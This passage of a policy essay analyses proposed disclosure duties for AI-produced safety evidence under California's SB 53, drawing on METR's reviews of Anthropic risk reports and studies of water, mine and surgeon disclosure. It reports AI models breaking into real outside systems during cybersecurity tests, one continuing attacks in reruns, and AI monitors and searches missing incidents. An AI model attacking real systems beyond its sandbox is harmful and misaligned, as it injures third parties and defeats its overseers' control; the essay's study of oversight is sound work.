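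The example duty has a gap here too, because it does not cover a decision to run a cybersecurity test. An entry about an earlier decision might have shown that the company trusted an AI system to judge its models' behaviour, but it would not have shown that the sandbox had a hole. Investigators therefore need incident reports alongside the record of reliance, so that they can compare a company's statements with actual failures. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

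Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the break-ins only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is slightly too strong for OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity. It fits Anthropic's case better, because neither Anthropic nor the victims detected those break-ins at the time, and the company found them months later by searching its own records. Freedman has a stake in this argument because he runs Fathom, an organisation that supports a bill to create independent verifiers, but the facts about Anthropic come from the company itself.

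### Consequences from other laws

OpenAI still faced consequences despite the gap in SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of an inquiry into incidents caused by OpenAI and its models. By mid-November he had sued OpenAI. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), he claims that the company's lack of safeguards led to the hack.

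A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had already sued before the hack. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the suit, filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that the company launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings.

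With these cases, L in the deterrence calculation no longer depends on SB 53's fines. Bonta needed a subpoena to find out what OpenAI knew, and 15 states had to write and ask. If an entry had been on file, they could have started from a dated statement and asked for the documents behind it. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, so the cases are better evidence that governments will investigate than that companies will pay.

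All this happened within about four months of the hack, which is fast for a government. But the harm was obvious, the victim was known, and OpenAI had confirmed its role. A grader's mistake will rarely be so easy to trace. If a model helps someone plan a poisoning, the police may never learn that the person used a model.

### Who can compare the entry with the facts

Employees can make the comparison before anything has gone wrong, without needing the company to grant them access. A safety researcher who knows that nobody read the 480 refusals can see at once that the company's entry is false.

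SB 53 gives such people some protection. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may not stop covered employees from disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company endangers public health or safety, or has broken the act. If the example duty were part of the act, reporting a false entry would count as reporting a violation of the act.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer who happens to see the grading logs, may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The remedies are also limited, since an employee who sues under the act can obtain only a court order and lawyers' fees, as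 Regulatory Oversight notes. California's general whistleblower law may offer more to someone who reports a breach of the law, but a person with valuable company shares at stake would want to be sure of that before reporting.

Officials can make the comparison if they have the skills. California's Office of Emergency Services now has at least one specialist, who helped write the Carnegie study. Two other contributors to the study have joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that governments must compete with AI companies for such people.

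From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but ZwillGen notes that it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Members of the public will learn that incidents occurred but won't be able to match any of them to a particular developer's entry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers can check a company's statements against the facts without waiting for an accident, provided the company gives them access. The best record of such checks in 2026 is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic.

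In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which METR pointed out could mean anything from 0% to 50%.

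Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, and readers of the published report could not have found it out. METR also objected that the survey's title and introduction told staff it was meant to help rule the danger in or out, and that contacting only the more worried respondents could bias the result.

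METR judged the report's conclusion correct but its evidence inadequate. The reviewers relied partly on their own tests and partly on the public having used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. The survey recorded human judgments rather than AI ones, but the case shows that a true conclusion can rest on weak evidence. A review after the fact can catch this even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas an investigation triggered only by a failure would never begin.

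The August report covered more capable models, and Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed two sections of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. According to Mowshowitz, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

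METR had far more access on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Section reviewed | Report | Review | Days | What METR could see | Anthropic's control |
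|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | 24 February | Completed 27 April | 62 | Non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could veto publication; redacted nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | 14 August | 20 October | 67 | Internal version of the report only | Could veto publication; redacted nothing |
| Automated research, August report | 14 August | 5 November | 83 | Private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

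SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) is the source for the date of the August report. METR's terms improved over the year. In April the reviewers said they hoped to replace Anthropic's general veto with a right to redact, and by November that change was in place for the high-access work.

Greater access also meant more confidential information to protect. Alongside the November review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let the reviewers state their main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable worry, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor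 do the same. But the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's word for much of the argument, even though METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public version of METR's study still contained enough for others to make their own comparisons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company's policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her reading does not prove that the statement to investors was misleading, but both documents would be relevant to a lawyer representing disappointed shareholders.

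### What a late review can still achieve

Two or three months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Anthropic put an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview into internal use on the day it issued its February report. METR's review does not apply to that model. By the time the reviewers finished, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 62 days, and its system card had been public for 20 days. The November review appeared 113 days after the cut-off for the models it assessed. OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in less time than that.

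A faster review is possible. METR published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the version it assessed. By then Anthropic had sent a revised document, and METR (2026) expected the public report to change to match it. The reviewers also expected the company to correct the miscounted survey answer, and wrote a second version of their February review on that assumption. Without such corrections, a later investigator would start from a false record.

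Preparing for a reviewer can uncover failures too. After the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic used an AI search to look for similar incidents in its records and reported three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic found a fourth break-in there, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company had relied on the search without measuring how much it missed.

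Regular reports also make a company revisit its own statements. In the August report, which includes a review by Claude, Anthropic revealed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. It made that correction without an outsider having to expose the problem.

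A late finding can still lead a company to restrict a model, because models stay in use long after their release. But restricting a model can't recover information it has already given to an attacker, or easily undo the work it has done on its successors. If METR had concluded in April that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, Anthropic could have withdrawn it the same day, but would then have had to recheck two months of research that had used the model.

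## Effects on the developer before the decision

A developer that checks its AI-produced evidence before using a model is less likely to have to recheck months of research later. Supporters of mandated disclosure hope it would lead developers to check earlier.

### How writing an entry could change a decision

Even if nobody else reads a disclosure, the company that writes it does. Suppose a developer will decide on Friday whether to release a model. On Monday an employee starts filling in the example duty's four fields and asks how many of the chemistry test's 9,600 supposed refusals a person has read. Managers had assumed that the chemists were reading a sample, but according to the logs, nobody has read any. At three minutes per answer, two chemists can read a random sample of 480 in a day and a half, so the company still has time to do this before Friday's decision.

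Before the decision, the disclosure duty works by making the company gather information about itself. Orts, writing in The Regulatory Review, calls this "reflexive" self-assessment. Similarly, Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while staff were preparing transcripts for METR.

A company that already knows the figure is zero may still not want to publish it, because its managers have to imagine a regulator, journalist or prosecutor reading the entry. The chance that any of them will read it may be small, but the check requires a delay of less than two days, and the deterrence calculation for later accountability justified a delay of about six.

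Comparison with other companies could add to the pressure. A safety team that checks 5% of its gradings may be satisfied until it learns that its competitors check 20%. Its members can cite the competitors' figure when they request more time for checking, and people choosing between job offers can ask about the difference.

Gathering information could help even if the company showed the entry to no one, but only if the company learned something from writing it. Expected scrutiny can put pressure on the company only if someone might plausibly read the entry. Comparison requires several companies to report figures that mean the same thing, and at least the companies themselves have to see one another's figures.

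### Publishing records that officials already had

American water suppliers provide some of the best evidence that disclosure can change the discloser's behavior. A 1996 law requires them to report to their customers every year on water quality, including any violations of safety standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger ones, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

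Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, extended the research to 46,900 suppliers across the country. The law requires suppliers with up to 500 customers to provide a report only on request, those with more to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and those with at least 10,000 to mail it. The researchers matched suppliers above each threshold with similar ones below it, and compared how violations changed in the two groups once reporting began. If the groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the stricter rule.

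Suppliers that had to publish a report committed about a third fewer health violations. The effect lasted until at least 2001, when the study ends. To test whether the groups' violation rates had already been diverging before the rule, the researchers repeated the analysis as if it had begun in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found no effect for any of those years.

Customers can hardly have caused the fall by going elsewhere, because nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies. Even if every household had switched to bottled water for drinking, tap water use would have dropped by only about 3%. Political pressure is also an unlikely explanation, since suppliers responded about equally in rich and poor counties, and in Democratic and Republican ones. Baker and colleagues think operators probably learned to run their systems better, but they reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others,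 because they had no data on what operators did.

Suppliers had been reporting the same violations to regulators for years, so they didn't discover the violations by writing to customers. Violations had already fallen in 1998, and customers didn't receive the first reports, which covered that year, until 1999. Suppliers seem to have responded to the prospect of having to publish.

The evidence has some weak points. The two studies found effects of similar size but differ on which requirement produced them. In Massachusetts the effect came from mailing the report, while in the national data publishing it had a clear effect and mailing it did not. The national effect also disappeared when one test excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, so the larger suppliers may account for much of it. Federal records are also incomplete, because states correctly report only about 76% of health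 violations.

Mine safety provides a cleaner test of whether scrutiny matters, because American mines' safety records were already public when the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the SEC to repeat them in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. According to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 registered owners. Inspectors issued about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection at their mines, and injuries fell by 13%.

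The mine owners learned nothing new about their mines by copying records they already had into their financial reports. The published abstract of *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* points to the influence of investors, because share prices reacted to the disclosures and mutual fund holdings also suggested greater awareness of safety. The mines also became less productive. The owners had probably changed how people worked, since improving only their paperwork would have given them no reason to produce less.

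The example duty could affect a developer even if it already knows how few gradings its staff check. The mine study suggests that a known figure can still change behaviour once it appears in a document that investors take seriously.

Power plants responded in a similar way. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their greenhouse gas emissions to the federal government, which publishes them. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants subject to this rule cut their emission rates by 7% compared with other plants.

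### Being compared with competitors

The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which began in 1998, are the most famous case of disclosure through comparison. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had improved hygiene, shifted business and cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

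Ho and colleagues had believed the finding themselves. They were designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle when they noticed that food poisoning cases vary so much by chance that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They therefore extended the original five years of Los Angeles hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009.

The longer record includes a large salmonella outbreak in southern California. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were falling well before the grades began. The researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not introduced grades and found almost the same "effect". The apparent effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California and corrected the statistical model.

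Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion. They found that illness had fallen much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but not significantly more than in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have influenced restaurants in nearby counties too. That could explain some of the improvement in those counties in 1998, but not a decline in illness that began four years earlier. The grades may have prevented some illness, but the hospital data are no longer good evidence that they did.

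Ho and colleagues did not re-examine inspection scores or diners' choices, so the grades may still have made kitchens cleaner. But scores can also rise because inspectors grade more generously. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that Los Angeles inspectors became more lenient over time, and cites Ho's research on grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

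More recent evidence comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to post restaurants' hygiene scores online. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive another, which suggests that they improved their hygiene or at least learned to satisfy the inspector.

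Comparison can motivate people to improve even without pressure from customers. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which publishes report cards on their results. Some of what surgeons learned about their own performance was new to them and unrelated to how many patients would choose them. They responded four times as strongly to this information as to profit incentives. Apparently they wanted to be good surgeons and disliked finding out that they were worse than they had thought.

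Many people who work on AI safety presumably want to do it well, so learning that their company was the only one to check no AI gradings might affect them more than a small fine would affect their employer. But they might not learn this if developers filed their entries confidentially, as with California's summaries on internal use. A safety team would then see only its own figure, unless the state agency told each company how it compared with the rest.

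### Improving the figure instead of the work

Surgeon report cards also did harm by giving surgeons a reason to turn away some sick patients. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that no database records. A surgeon could therefore get a better rating by turning away people who were sicker than their records showed.

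Early studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements in care, but nearly all of them looked only at patients who had the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, instead followed elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. People who have heart attacks usually go to hospital whatever a surgeon prefers, so the report cards could not easily change who was in this group.

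The average bypass patient in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those in other states, judging by hospital use in the previous year, but the average heart attack patient did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the additional operations went to healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the rate of returning to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Hospital spending also rose. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

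One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where they may have received better care. The study also ends in 1994, too early to capture slow improvements in surgery. Kolstad's finding that surgeons responded to their own results doesn't contradict the study, since a surgeon can work harder and still avoid risky patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

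An AI developer could respond to a disclosure mandate by avoiding tests that are hard to check. A chemist can read an answer to a chemistry question in minutes, but a specialist could need a whole day to read the log of a model's work on company software. If a low share of human-checked evidence looks bad, a developer can run fewer tests that produce long logs and more that produce short answers. Its disclosure would then look better, but the developer would know less about whether its model deceives people.

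Cruder methods would also work, such as counting an answer as checked after a chemist had glanced at it for ten seconds or read only an AI-written summary of it. Some water suppliers have used similar methods. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that some timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation. Their own study tested whether suppliers also added more disinfectant to kill bacteria, even though this creates more of the harmful chemicals that disinfection leaves behind. They found no sign of this, though regulators measured only some of those chemicals at the time.

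### When accountability improves thinking

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how expecting scrutiny affects individuals. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when having to justify a judgment reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. People become more self-critical if they know, before they form a view, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose opinion they don't know. It also helps if the audience will ask how they reached their conclusion and not just what it was.

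When people prepare for objections that a well-informed critic might raise, they examine the evidence carefully, especially whatever doesn't fit. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism". If they know what the audience thinks, they can take the easier option of agreeing with it. And if they have already committed themselves, they can put their effort into defending what they did.

These conditions are demanding. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify their past statements. He also said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists ways accountability can do harm, such as making people more defensive and more committed to failing projects.

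Professionals may be especially inclined to please the people they answer to. In the study *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or what the people they answered to would accept, and it made them more confident whether or not they were right.

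The example duty would meet some of the conditions for better thinking. It would be a standing rule, so safety staff would know before they ran a test that the company would have to describe it. The company would also have to explain, in the field for human checks, how staff reached their conclusion. But those staff answer first to their own managers, who usually want to release the model on schedule and say so openly. An outside reviewer whose opinion staff can't predict would be a better audience, if staff expected questions from that reviewer.

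The effect on developers also depends a lot on when they write the entry. A safety lead who drafts it at the start of testing has a reason to look for weaknesses in the grader while there is time to fix them, whereas one who fills it in the day before an announced launch has a reason to look for arguments that the grader was good enough. The field about the alternative decision is especially vulnerable to this kind of justification, because "we would have released the model anyway" defends the decision and is almost impossible to disprove.

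The experiments also concern people who expect to explain themselves personally, whereas the example duty requires the company to explain itself. If a lawyer writes the entry and the people who chose the grader never see it, the duty gives them no added reason to be careful.

Tetlock and Mellers wrote about intelligence analysts, who face much the same problem as AI safety staff. Analysts' judgments about rare events, such as a country secretly building a nuclear weapon, are hard to score, so their employers tend to judge them on their methods. Under American rules from 2007, analysts are supposed to describe how reliable their sources are and how certain they are of their conclusions. Judging analysts on their methods is fairer than blaming them for bad luck, but it can produce "Potemkin-village facades" of rigour, which exist to deflect awkward questions.

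Judging people by results also has problems. Tetlock and Mellers recount that the food company H. J. Heinz once paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers manipulated the timing of shipments to make earnings rise steadily, at a cost to the company. Tetlock and Mellers recommend experimenting with a mixture of the two approaches. The example duty's field for human checks already combines them if it records both the number of gradings checked and the number of errors found.

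Accountability can also make people more cautious without making them better at the task. A developer worried about scrutiny could set its AI grader to flag 1,000 chemistry answers instead of 400. The chemists would probably catch more dangerous answers, but they would have to read hundreds more harmless ones, and the grader would be no better at telling the two apart. The extra reading may be worthwhile when the dangerous answers concern chemical weapons.

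### Whether accountable people check machines

Research on automation bias is closer to the problem of AI graders than most of the experiments on accountability are. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a test in which 80 students in a simulated cockpit had to follow a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

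Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the correct information was on their screen. On average they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so overconfidence in it doesn't explain these errors. The aid still improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

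An AI grader could have the same mixed effects. It may find more problems than tired staff would, but also make staff less likely to find the ones it misses. Staff therefore still need to look at what the grader passed.

It is uncertain whether accountability makes them do so. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling some professional pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on how well they did on simulated flights in a highly automated cockpit.

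Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, and it doesn't show that feeling responsible causes checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The difference between pilots and students may arise because pilots are always accountable for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Safety staff at an AI developer are probably more like the pilots. Many already take the risks seriously, and having to fill in a disclosure form may not change those who don't.

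Experience offers limited protection against wrong advice from an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Few researchers have tested whether accountability helps. Wilkins notes in a thesis that most research on accountability concerns people working with other people, and very little concerns people working with automated systems. No experiment seems to have tested whether a duty to disclose makes people check an AI grader.

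A pilot who doubts the computer can glance at a reliable gauge, but a safety team has no such gauge and must spend days reading transcripts. That makes checking less likely, even among people who feel responsible. On the other hand, a release committee doesn't have to react within seconds, so someone can show its members the figure for human checks and ask them to stop and think about it.

### What could be measured at an AI developer

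Disclosure worked best for water, mines and power plants, where the same measurement was available every year for many similar sites. Government inspectors issued the mine citations, and water suppliers had to test for specified contaminants against legal limits. An AI developer, by contrast, would choose its own tests and grader and report on both.

Errors in safety judgment are also much harder to count than injuries. If a grader wrongly passes a dangerous answer and nobody reads it, the company has no record of the error. A low number of known errors may mean that the grader is good or that nobody checked its judgments.

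The four fields of the example duty differ in how far they could overcome these problems:

| Field of the example duty | Could regulators measure it repeatedly and compare developers? | How the entry could improve without better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that rested on AI-produced evidence | Poorly, because each developer decides how to divide up its conclusions | Merge several conclusions into one |
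| The model that produced the evidence | Partly, because the company knows the model's ancestry, but there is no agreed scale for how closely two models are related | Choose an unrelated grader that is less accurate |
| How much humans checked, and the result | Yes, if all developers sample at random and mean the same thing by a check | Read faster, or run only tests that are easy to read |
| The decision without the evidence | Only if the release committee records a provisional decision before it sees the evidence | Claim that the decision would have been the same |

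The field for human checks is the most promising. If chemists read 480 randomly chosen refusals before every release, the company can repeat the measurement of the error rate and others can compare the results. The share of planted dangerous answers that the grader catches could be used the same way, but developers would need to plant equally difficult examples, because easier ones would raise a company's score.

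Some differences would remain. For example, checking 5% of 10,000 short answers is not comparable with checking 5% of 100 long logs, so regulators would have to compare the same kind of test at each company.

Even with good entries, nobody could soon establish that the duty had made AI models safer. Baker and colleagues could detect an effect on drinking water because they had 562,800 yearly records, and suppliers violated a health standard in 6.9% of them. Suppose AI graders cause serious errors in 3% of developers' decisions, and the example duty reduces this by a third, as disclosure did with water violations. Researchers would need about 3,800 decisions made under the duty and as many made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Eight developers that each made ten such decisions a year would take about 95 years to make that many,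 and someone would also have to discover the errors.

A change in checking would be much easier to detect. If the duty raised the share of decisions in which staff read a random sample from 10% to 50%, about 20 decisions before the rule and 20 after would in principle be enough to detect the change. In practice, researchers would need more, because decisions at the same company tend to resemble one another. They would also need old logs to show what staff did before the rule, and they would have no obvious comparison group. The water researchers had thousands of suppliers on either side of each threshold, whereas only a handful of AI developers are likely to have revenues near the $500 million at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Still, eight developers would make 40 decisions in about six months, so a regulator with the old logs could tell fairly quickly whether companies had begun to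 check more.

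## Three cases of AI-produced safety evidence disclosed in 2026

No regulator has such logs yet, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic published some of the information they would contain. It described how an AI agent searched test transcripts for break-ins, how a model searched contractors' conversations for biological misuse, and how a model reviewed the company's own risk report. Anthropic volunteered these details, so the cases show how much outsiders can learn from an unusually open developer.

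### A search that left out some transcripts

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic started looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests and found three within a day. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

That post reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. At ten minutes per run, one person would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read them all, so an alert reader could have guessed that software did most of the review. But the post doesn't mention that an AI agent carried out the search, or how much of the agent's work staff checked.

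Anthropic first told readers on 9 September that it had used an "agentic search", in which an AI system works through a task in many steps. It said it relied on this search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed the transcripts in which staff found the fourth break-in while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts also came from tests with internet access.

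Reading a random sample, the usual remedy, would not have caught this error. If staff had read 300 of the 141,006 searched runs and found nothing wrong, they would have learned something about the searched runs but nothing about the runs outside the search. To find the gap, they would have needed to compare the list of searched runs with a separate record of every test the company had run. The example duty's field for human checks therefore also needs to cover how the developer decided what the AI system should examine.

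The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered two questions: which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Neither question requires technical knowledge. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in after the letter was written.

### The wider search

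Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, and an unknown incident might look different. The company's summary doesn't include a miss rate or the number of transcripts, out of the 9.2 million, that staff read. Claude did not review the other 98% of the 481 million, so the result also depends on how well the first scan worked.

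The July post had also relied on AI-produced evidence when it called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It noted as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

Staff later tested this account by rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. The newest model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing that the internet was simulated. It also concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The correction came 41 days after the original post.

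As a result, Anthropic added pre-release tests for these behaviours and signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. It also began to publish reports on model behaviour between releases. One of these, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes four groups of milder incidents that had minimal effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had by then extended its automated monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. Claude models do much of that monitoring, so Anthropic responded to a gap in one AI search partly by using more AI review.

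This case mostly supports the view that disclosure serves accountability. The July post gave Congress a specific number to question, and later readers can compare the two accounts. But the prospect of publishing did not make Anthropic measure how well its search worked before publishing, because it was in a hurry. Hurrying had a benefit, because the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

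There is also some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. OpenAI's announcement led a competitor to search its own records within two days. That pressure, like METR's review, came from outside the company doing the checking.

### The contractors' conversations

Anthropic's August risk report gave details of the bioweapon filters that had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to Constantin, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access.

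To check whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent through the platforms and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Some came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the company can fix the problem.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
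|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also acknowledged that finding this gap made it more likely that similar problems existed.

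This is a better disclosure than most. It names the model, gives the number of flagged transcripts and explains how staff chose what to read. A reader can see that people checked every flagged transcript that didn't come from the company's own teams or from an exercise.

The sample of 30 is less reassuring, because real misuse would be hard to distinguish from red-teaming, which is meant to provoke harmful answers. Even if staff were right that none of the 30 contained misuse, as many as 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could have, at 95% confidence.

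### What a reader can infer without the miss rate

The larger question is what Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Constantin's account gives no miss rate and doesn't mention humans reading the unflagged conversations. Anthropic does know how to measure misses. The contents list of its report includes three pages on evaluating the AI monitors that watch internal use, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the results, including real problems those monitors missed.

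A reader can still work out how much the missing number matters. Suppose that N conversations outside the exercises contained clear misuse and that Sonnet 5 had the same independent chance, s, of flagging each one. Assume too that staff would have recognised any it flagged. The chance that they would find no misuse is then

(1 − s)^N

If that chance is below 5%, N is probably too high. The table shows the largest N that passes this test.

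| Share of harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 misses | Most that could plausibly exist |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 13 |
| 95% | 58 |
| 99% | 298 |

Anthropic's conclusion is therefore fairly robust to ordinary mistakes. Even if the model missed half the harmful conversations, there were probably no more than four among the 133 million exchanges. But the difference between one and 13 still matters, because a single successful conversation about a biological weapon could do great harm.

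The assumption of independence is the weak point. If the harmful conversations shared a feature that Sonnet 5 handles badly, such as a language it reads poorly, it could miss all of them. An average miss rate would not reveal this, so Anthropic would have to report the rate separately for the kinds of conversation it expected to be hardest.

Reading unflagged conversations at random would be impractical here. If ten of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, staff would have to read about 34 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For misuse this rare, the developer has to test the searcher with known harmful examples instead.

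Anthropic may already have such examples. Its red-teamers wrote the sort of message that Sonnet 5 was used to find, and the model flagged 378 of their transcripts. If the company counted all the transcripts in which red-teamers sought seriously harmful biological help, it could estimate the share that the model found. A total of 400 would suggest that it catches about 95%, and 3,780 would suggest 10%. The estimate would be rough, since red-teamers may write more obvious requests than someone with a real plan, but it would be enough for readers to know which row of the table to look at.

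### The report that did not find the gap

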